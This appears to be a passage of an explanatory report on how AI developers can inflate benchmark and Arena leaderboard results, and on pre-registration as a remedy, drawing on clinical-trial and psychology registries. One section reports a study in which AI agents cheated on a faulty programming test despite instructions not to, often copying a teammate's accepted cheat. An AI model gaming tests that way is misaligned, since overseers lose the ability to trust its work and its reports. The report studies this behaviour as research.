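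New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. Suppose the winning variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes, and those votes still count toward its score after launch. After 2,000 new votes the excess falls to about 7 points, and after 10,000 to about 2. Arena is right that the bias disappears over time, but it is largest at launch, when the press reports the score and customers are deciding whether to switch.

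Arena could remove this bias immediately by discarding all votes cast before the release. It can already filter votes by date. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which gives no reason for the change.

### Pleasing the voters

If a variant suits the site's voters better than it suits other users, new votes do not correct for this, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones. Willison mentions that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well on the site without necessarily making a model more useful. A developer with 27 variants can find out which style wins and release a model that uses it.

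Arena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This position is reasonable if readers understand that the score measures what visitors to one website like, but it is less convincing when a company presents first place as proof that it has the most capable model.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much training on the site's data helps. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that battles from the site made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

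| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain in the paper's abstract. Arena replied that the experiment is weak evidence about the live site, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and a language model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But that correlation was measured on models in general, and might be weaker for models trained on this kind of data.

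Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the training helped only on Arena's kind of prompt. But training a model to write better answers would not necessarily raise its score on a multiple-choice exam, even if the answers were better for everyone. Testing on everyday requests from people who do not use the site would have been more informative.

The site's prompts also repeat, which makes past data more useful for predicting future tests. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. Arena has since reduced the influence of repeated prompts with a rule, announced in July 2025, that limits how many votes it keeps on the most common ones. The rule removes about 10% of all votes.

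### Unequal access

Private testing would be unfair if only some developers could benefit from it, even if the gain were small. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that a few preferred companies knew about. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

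Those nine tests weaken the claim that Arena shut out smaller companies, although at least four of them were part of the audit. But a rule that applies to everyone can still favour large companies, which can afford to train dozens of variants. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger competitor because it could choose the best of several, while the competitor submitted only one.

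The dispute is also about data. Developers that serve their own models receive every prompt visitors send to those models, and can learn from them what visitors ask. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request the data, and receives only 20% of it. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

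The two sides disagreed about the share of data that goes to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting 8.8%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download without getting everything used to build them. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

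Singh and colleagues also found that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it gives companies that are already ahead more data to improve their next models.

### Recommendations and current rules

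Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them and parts of others.

| Recommendation in the audit | Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Sends private results only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Allows multiple variants, as far as the system has room |
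| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Retires models for reasons such as age, price and quality, with no quotas |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Usually gives public models equal chances, but may show new and leading ones more often |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Keeps a public list |

The last recommendation addressed the incomplete record of retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort the rankings because visitors' prompts change over time. For instance, if a model leaves before coding questions become common, its score will not reflect how well it writes code.

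Arena's main new safeguard is a label on the scores of models that were tested privately before release. In its reply to the audit, Arena planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Under the rule that took effect in September 2025, Arena marks the score of any pre-tested model as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes, without stating how many that is. The label warns readers that the score may change, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

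Arena also introduced rules that address the Llama 4 problem. A developer can have a model listed shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but mentions agent mode, which Arena's leaderboards have covered since June 2026. It limits the leaderboard to companies' own foundation models, which must be available worldwide. It also omits a sentence that had let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release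 Notes* (2026) lists no change to these rules among Arena's updates from 4 November to 3 December 2026.

Arena sells evaluations, which gives it a business reason to be cautious about stricter rules. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualised revenue from evaluations at $100 million. Developers may also have good reasons for secrecy before a launch. Arena could respect those reasons by waiting until after the release and publishing only the number of variants and the votes each received. Readers could then estimate how much of a score might be luck, though not how far the developer had fitted the model to voters' tastes.

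Publishing every score would not fully solve the problem either. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that even on a site where every entry appears on the leaderboard, a developer can improve its chance of coming first by entering identical copies of a model, provided that the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck.

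The proposed solution is to make developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1500 and the second 1520, both receive 1500. If the first scores 1520 and the second 1500, each keeps its own score. In both cases the developer's best result is the score of the copy it ranked first, so entering the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher score. In simulations based on Arena's data, this method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made some mistakes ranking their own models.

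## How pre-registered evaluation works

To cherry-pick, a developer has to see its results before it decides which ones to report. Pre-registration reverses that order, because the developer has to file its plan first. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, trace the modern practice to 1974, when Martin Johnson introduced it at a new journal of parapsychology to make the field's experiments more rigorous. (NLP, or natural language processing, is research on software that handles human language.)

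### From plan to final report

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an AI evaluation into six phases. The evaluators set their goals, design the tests and the analysis, and write a project plan, which they file in a time-stamped repository. They collect the data only after filing the plan, then analyse them and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They file the report next to the plan so that readers can compare the two.

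Registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted date each plan and let its author keep it private for a time. A developer that wants to keep an unreleased model secret can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. Anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the code, which would differ if even one letter had changed. The date should still come from a third party, because a developer controls the clocks on its own computers.

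*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a model release that followed this procedure. Li registered the evaluation on OSF shortly after midnight on 1 October 2026 and amended the registration about 15 hours later, before the released model had made any test predictions. Li froze the model the next afternoon, then ran the test. The paper reports all four planned criteria, marks unplanned analyses as exploratory, and discloses that the test data had been used once before.

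Pre-registration allows changes as long as the report discloses them. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful omissions in medical answers, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty answers, but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4 for omission. The table also shows that under the original plan, five of six models had the predicted level of omission and GPT-5.2 did not. Readers can see that the finding for GPT-5.2 depends on how its empty answers were handled.

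### Registered reports and the NeurIPS workshops

A plain pre-registration needs only a third party willing to timestamp a document, and nobody has to approve the plan. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the methods, and a journal or conference accepts the paper before any results exist. Researchers then have little reason to hide a disappointing result, since they can publish either way, and the reviewers can send back a vague plan. But registered reports are harder to organise because somebody has to find qualified reviewers, as *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out.

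NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, which used registered reports despite the name. The format does not seem to have spread. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues wrote that the 2021 workshop and a similar one at a 2019 computer vision conference had apparently not yet led to publications or changed how researchers work, although the 2021 workshop's website promised papers. They did not assess the 2020 workshop. In December 2023, Hofman and colleagues still believed that declaring plans in advance was uncommon in predictive modelling.

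### A sample plan

Suppose a developer hopes to announce that its new model, N, is better than a rival, R. Its plan might contain these entries.

| Entry | What the developer commits to | Selection this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | N answers more questions correctly than R, averaged over three kinds of work | Narrowing the claim to whatever N turns out to do best |
| Model versions | One frozen version of N, and the best version of R on sale that day, both by exact identifier | Testing many variants of N, or using an outdated R |
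| Benchmarks | Named versions of one coding, one science and one long-document test | Dropping a test on which N trails |
| Primary metric | Percentage of questions answered correctly | Switching to a metric that favours N |
| Harness | One public harness, with the same tools and limits, and both models at their highest effort setting | Giving N better settings |
| Attempts | One per question | Reporting the best of several tries |
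| Sample size | 600 random questions per test, with no look at the scores until the end | Stopping while N is ahead |
| Exclusions | One rerun after a server fault; crashes and timeouts count as wrong | Excluding questions that N failed |
| Averaging rule | Plain mean of the three percentages | Choosing between mean and median afterwards |
| Improvement | A lead of at least 2 points | Presenting any lead, however small, as a win |

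The last entry depends on the sample size. Both models answer the same 1,800 questions, and each question adds 1 to N's lead if only N is right, subtracts 1 if only R is right, and otherwise adds nothing. Suppose exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions. If the models are equally good, the average lead has a standard error of

√(0.20/1,800) = 0.0105,

or about 1.05 percentage points. An equally good N would therefore reach a 2-point lead by luck about 3% of the time. If N is really 3 points better, it will reach that lead about 83% of the time.

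Without the plan, the developer could report whichever of the three tests gave N its largest lead. That would give it three chances to find a lead by luck, each on a test with only 600 questions and a larger standard error. If the two models were equally good, N would still lead by 2 points or more on at least one test about 36% of the time.

Software can enforce some of these entries. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a program checked the model identifier returned with every answer against the one in the plan and stopped the test if they differed. The researchers also left flawed plans unedited so that readers could see the rules each experiment ran under.

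A plan can also include the wording of a negative result. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, specified in advance the expected range for each main claim and the text to be published if that claim failed. In the single run on the test data that followed, nine of the 13 predictions held exactly as written. The sample plan could commit the developer to publishing "this test did not show that N is better than R" if the lead is under 2 points.

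### Six researchers try a template

Hofman and colleagues designed a template for studies in which a model predicts an outcome from data. Researchers fill in the first part before training, stating the research question, the outcome, the input variables, the training and test data, any changes to the data, the metrics and the baselines. They fill in the second part after training but before the final test, recording the finished model's settings, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the first part.

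The first part is included because the way a problem is defined can affect how impressive the results look. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might report only the first result.

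To see how people would use the template, Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students work on the same problem for 90 minutes each. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 school survey, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors.

The template restrained some of the students. One had planned to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but used the mean because of the plan. All but one committed in advance to predicting categories instead of a numerical score. Hofman and colleagues think several would otherwise have tried both and chosen between them based on the training results. But they had to remind several students to commit to one option, so plans written without supervision might have been much looser.

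They then asked what the students would do if the model did worse on the final test than expected. Three said they would accept the result. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing it again, which would bias the score unless they reported it. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the plan. All of the students had just heard an explanation of why the plan existed. Six students from one university can't show how common this misunderstanding is, but a short briefing evidently doesn't always prevent it.

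### Seventeen registered experiments on AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used pre-registration on a much larger scale, in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, and instructions not to cheat. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

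Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a plan that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a range for each predicted result. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, a number based on simulations from earlier results. Vaid recorded the date and reason for any change made during an experiment. Vaid discloses planning the pooled analysis after running the experiments, and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

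Working in a series of short plans made it possible to follow up on unexpected results. In the second experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 7% of lone agents in the first experiment. The third experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

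The paper also reports results that weaken its main claim. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% against 32%), and in large networks none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Registration helped put all three findings on record, but it did not prevent the abstract from mentioning only the first, which is the one most readers would see.

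The dates of Vaid's plans are harder to verify than Li's. Vaid stored the plans in the project's own repository, to be released with the published article, and the main text mentions no outside registry.

### Objections from machine learning

Søgaard and colleagues write their discussion as a dialogue between an enthusiast and a sceptic. The sceptic argues that much research on language models is exploratory. For instance, researchers who studied how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages could hardly have predicted which patterns would be interesting. The enthusiast replies that researchers need not register exploratory work, as long as they label it as exploratory. The sceptic worries that people will come to treat registration as a sign of quality, and that this will push students towards safe, predictable questions.

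McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, also considered standard pre-registration impractical because model development is exploratory. They suggested regularly releasing new data or changing which data are used for testing. Their argument is convincing for building a model but much less so for announcing one, because a developer can experiment for months and still pre-register the final comparison. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests will guide development and which will judge the finished model.

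Another objection is that plans go out of date quickly. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tracked 20 models from four companies between August 2025 and May 2026. Someone who registered a plan on a random day in that period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next release, so a rival model named in the plan may be superseded by launch. The developer can instead register a rule for choosing the rival, such as "the highest-scoring rival on a named index seven days before launch". It can also file dated amendments, but the sceptic in the dialogue warns that frequent updates would defeat the purpose.

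Reviews also delay work in a field that values speed. The enthusiast answers that early criticism can save the cost of a badly designed experiment, and that experiments are becoming more expensive. The objection has little force against plain pre-registration, which requires no review. Li went from the first registration to a frozen model in about 37 hours.

Public benchmarks pose a harder problem because a developer may already have run them many times. Sceptics argue that if researchers must register before the data exist, each dataset can support only one registered study. Enthusiasts welcome the pressure this creates to build new tests. Even an honest developer can't fully rule out that a model saw a public benchmark during training. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four pre-registered studies, concedes that public benchmarks may have been in its models' training data. Sealed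 tests address this by keeping the questions hidden.

Thomas and colleagues propose another form of pre-registration for research that uses language models to label data. The researcher registers the prompts and settings, then runs them on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test this, they looked for false findings from 11 configurations on tasks where they knew the true answer. On a task about food diaries, 32 of the 44 false findings (73%) did not recur on the next model. Chance alone could explain this, because a model that guessed at random on the 100 items would cross their threshold for a false finding about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false findings would disappear on a second try. The result is therefore weak evidence that misleading prompts fail on new models, but it does show how many lucky findings a fresh test removes.

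The sceptic also fears that researchers who have publicly predicted a result will work harder to defend it, and that registering an idea will become an easy way to claim it before doing the work. Private registration reduces both risks, although two groups may then unknowingly do the same study. Søgaard and colleagues favour registration only for confirmatory research where a false result could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal software. They suggest it should perhaps also be required for training very large language models, because of the resources involved.

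### Ways around a plan

A developer can get around pre-registration by running the tests privately first, because the time stamp shows only that the plan is older than the official run. Suppose the developer tries N and R on twenty benchmarks, finds three on which N leads, and registers a plan to use those three. Running the same questions again would reproduce most of the luck in the first scores, so N would almost certainly win.

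Drawing new questions after registration would remove the benefit of that luck, but not of any real strength N has on those three benchmarks. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, because requiring even a small change would stop a developer from presenting a finished test as a new one. An honest evaluator can also disclose earlier runs. For example, the registration for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs completed before the plan was frozen and ten added afterwards.

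A developer that registers many plans and shows only one is again picking the best of many results. Under the sample plan, an equally good N has a 3% chance of passing. With ten such plans on independent sets of questions, its chance of passing at least one is about 25%. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. These rules work only if somebody looks for the missing studies, and a developer could spread its plans over several registries.

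A vague plan lets researchers make choices after seeing the results. "We will compare N with leading models on standard coding benchmarks" doesn't specify which models or which benchmarks, so almost any favourable table would fit it. Even Hofman and colleagues' template has a sample answer that lists two ways of measuring success joined by "or", perhaps as alternative examples. A researcher who copied it literally could still choose the metric after the results came in. For the choice of models, Thomas and colleagues suggest that a third party reading the plan should be able to tell whether any new model qualifies. The same standard would be useful for the plan's other entries.

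A precise prediction can hold for trivial reasons. In one of the studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, all seven registered predictions of one kind held, but four were trivial because the search for a better harness had selected the one it started with. The paper reports this, but a developer could have left it out and advertised seven successes out of seven.

### Proposals for developers

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make pre-registration part of model releases. The STREAM reporting standard (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) gives full credit only to developers that state whether they registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change their conclusion about risk. Another proposal, PREP-Eval, covers all kinds of evaluations, including those by leading developers. Carro and colleagues found that in recent system cards, developers justify their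 choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity and give little information about whether they ran others.

No major developer is known to have adopted any of these proposals by publicly naming the benchmarks for a release before testing the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public records for 635 benchmarks and found no links to pre-registrations. This is limited evidence of how rare pre-registration is, because their sources were mostly databases of scores and descriptions of benchmarks, which might not include such a link even if a plan existed. A pitch on the grant-funding site Manifund cites the same figure as a sign that almost nobody uses verifiable registration, but its author is developing a tool for it.

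Some evaluations outside the big companies' launch announcements are now pre-registered, including that of Li's small open model. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses pre-registration in its evaluations.

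## What registration has changed in medicine and psychology

AI developers have registered too few evaluations to show how registration affects published results. Medical researchers have used public registries for more than twenty years, and psychologists have published enough registered reports to compare with ordinary papers. Studies in both fields found far fewer positive results when researchers had committed to a plan in advance. The experience in medicine also shows the problems that arise when nobody checks published results against the plans.

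### Why medicine set up registries

A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients, usually by randomly assigning some to the treatment and others to a placebo. If journals mostly publish successful trials, doctors will overestimate how well drugs work, and they can't tell from the journals how many trials are missing. Prescrire's editorial *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) adds that researchers owe the results to the patients who took part.

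A registry is a public database where researchers record a trial's design before it starts, including the outcomes it will measure, such as deaths or scores on a depression scale. They name a primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment, and usually several secondary ones.

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would require advance registration for publication. In 2005, the rate of registration rose by 73% within five months. A second law, in 2007, made registration compulsory for many US trials and required researchers to post their results. According to *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science that tracks compliance, the 2007 law effectively came into force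 only for trials due after January 2018.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The best evidence of what journals leave out comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company applying to sell a new drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, then submit the results of that analysis with the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check. The FDA therefore has a list of trials that does not depend on their results.

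*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal literature. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For eight of the drugs, the reviews came from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
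|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All 74 trials | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Unpublished trials account for about half of this gap. If the published articles had all reported the FDA's conclusions, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have looked positive. The other 11 apparent successes came from outcome switching, in which researchers report different measures from those they planned. All 11 trials had failed on their primary outcome, and their articles highlighted a better result. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome.

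The drugs still outperformed the placebo on average, but by less than the journal articles indicated. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

A follow-up suggests that reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals published seven (47%) as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published results overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

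Registration may have made researchers more likely to report unsuccessful trials as failures. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials Turner and colleagues list, eight have a public registry number, and researchers published six of those eight as failures. They did so for only one of the seven trials without a number. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, so the difference may reflect how that drug's sponsors behaved. Turner and colleagues also think lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have improved reporting without any new rules.

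### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines whether results changed when registration began. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

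Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in trials finding a benefit. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so a shift towards comparing new treatments with effective drugs is unlikely to explain it. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, so a loss of industry support is also an unlikely cause. More precise trials should have found more benefits, not fewer. Greater willingness to publish failures is unlikely to be the cause either, because an earlier analysis found that 97% of the institute's large trials were published.

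The treatments in the later trials may have been worse, but Kaplan and Irvin reply that researchers had already studied nearly all of them and that the FDA had approved them. This is a weaker answer, since a drug approved for one purpose may fail at another. They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

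Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. This is the strongest evidence for registration, because if researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, close to the 57% of the earlier period.

Even so, the registered trials are all newer than the unregistered ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown cause and effect. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so many were probably under way before they could register. Registering partway through a trial can still stop researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering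 before the first patient enrols.

Large trials also often fail for reasons unrelated to registration. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials that four leading medical journals published between 2010 and 2025, well after the editors' announcement. In 25 of them, the primary outcome showed no significant effect. The share of such trials rose from three of five in the first six years to nine of 12 in the last five, while trials with at least 700 patients became much more common. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they illustrate that trial size and success rate can change at the same time.

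### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, which journals had accepted before the results existed, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Psychologists often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies, and they have most reason to repeat a study when they doubt its result. They may also choose the format more often for risky predictions than for safe ones, because it lets them publish whatever the result.

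A simple model shows how much this could explain. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. If researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance and report everything, the expected share of positive results is

*t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05.

At 90% power, which is high for psychology, registered reports would produce 44% positive results if about 46% of their hypotheses were true. If 80% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true, honest reporting would produce 73% positive results. Different hypotheses could explain more than half of the gap between 44% and 96%, but not all of it, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, only 90% of the results would be positive. Honest reporting could reach 96% only if almost every hypothesis were true and studies almost never missed a real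 effect.

Scheel and colleagues also think registered reports plausibly reduce selective publication, false positives or both. Their comparison is weaker evidence about plain pre-registration, because a journal can still reject a paper for its disappointing result.

### Checking 67 trials against their plans

A registry prevents outcome switching only if someone compares the published results with the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Where possible, they used a detailed plan written before the trial began, and otherwise they used the registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

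Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were unplanned.

The 87% figure covers all discrepancies, including those that might not affect a trial's conclusion, such as a missing secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome, which is a better measure of serious failures. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined this question and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

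The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

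*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *British Medical Journal* published its two letters only as online comments, but formally corrected one trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, although it had the best record on primary outcomes.

The *Annals* editors wrote that specifying outcomes in advance matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", since the original plan may be flawed. That is a good reason to let researchers change a plan, provided they disclose the change. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet their articles included an average of about three or four new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they had been added. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took Goldacre and colleagues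 between one and seven hours per trial.

Some editors also complained that registry entries were vague or out of date. The complaint was fair, since the team found three conflicting sets of outcomes for one trial in two registries and a plan from the same period. But vague entries give researchers more freedom to choose a favourable outcome, which is a reason to demand better entries.

### Trials that never report

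Many researchers register a trial and then never post its results. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The agency had analyzed trials that were very likely subject to the reporting law and found no results for 29.6% of them. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined or how many trials tested drugs and how many tested devices, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

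Other researchers report their results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, the studies' results took longer to appear than the one year the law allows.

The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day for not correcting a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. The table of notices on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight recipients, the earliest from April 2021, but no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October 2026. In 2022, Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

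Trial results sometimes go unreported for reasons other than concealing a failure. Among trials completed in France in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials but only 21% of public-sector trials had results in a registry within three years, according to Prescrire. Public hospitals and universities usually have no drug to sell, so many of them probably neglected the paperwork, but readers can't tell whether a missing result was neglected or concealed.

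### What carries over to AI models

Medical registration relies on trials being expensive and hard to hide. Each heart trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample cost more than $500,000 a year, and every trial involves patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, who all know about it. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000 each, but many benchmarks are much cheaper, and a developer can run one privately overnight and again the next day.

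This makes a time stamp less informative for a benchmark than for a trial. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so a company would need 40 trials on average to get one success. Few companies could afford that, but a developer can try 40 combinations of prompts and settings before registering a plan that names the best one.

AI development also lacks an outside record of unpublished results. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because companies had to give the FDA their results to get a drug approved. AI developers face no comparable requirement to submit every benchmark run before selling a model. The closest equivalent is the record kept by an organisation that runs its own test. Arena, for instance, has a record of every private variant tested on its site, but it sends those results only to the developer.

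Such records help readers only if somebody publishes them. The FDA knows why it refuses to approve a drug, but for years the public mostly heard the company's account. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites a 2015 internal analysis, which found that companies left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns when they announced the refusals.

The protection against outcome switching carries over much better. One benchmark run can produce an overall accuracy, scores for a dozen subjects and several measures of cost, just as one heart trial measures many outcomes. Naming the main metric in advance is therefore useful in both fields, but it does not make the metric worth measuring. Unlike a reduction in deaths, a higher benchmark score matters only if it predicts useful work.

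Registration of clinical trials rose quickly once journals made it a condition of publication, which researchers badly wanted. Many researchers ignored the duty to post results, which was backed only by fines that were never imposed. A conference, leaderboard or large customer could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to consider unregistered results. It would also have to check the final report against the registered plan, which medical journals often failed to do. This should be easier for benchmarks than for trials, because software can do much of the checking.

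Outsiders can often repeat a test of an AI model within days of its release, while repeating a heart trial takes years and thousands of new patients. Independent reruns can therefore expose an inflated score even when the developer registered nothing, although they can't recover the results of variants it never released. A developer may also replace a model within months, so a one-year deadline for disclosing results, like the one in US law, would often reveal the missing results only after customers had switched to the next model.

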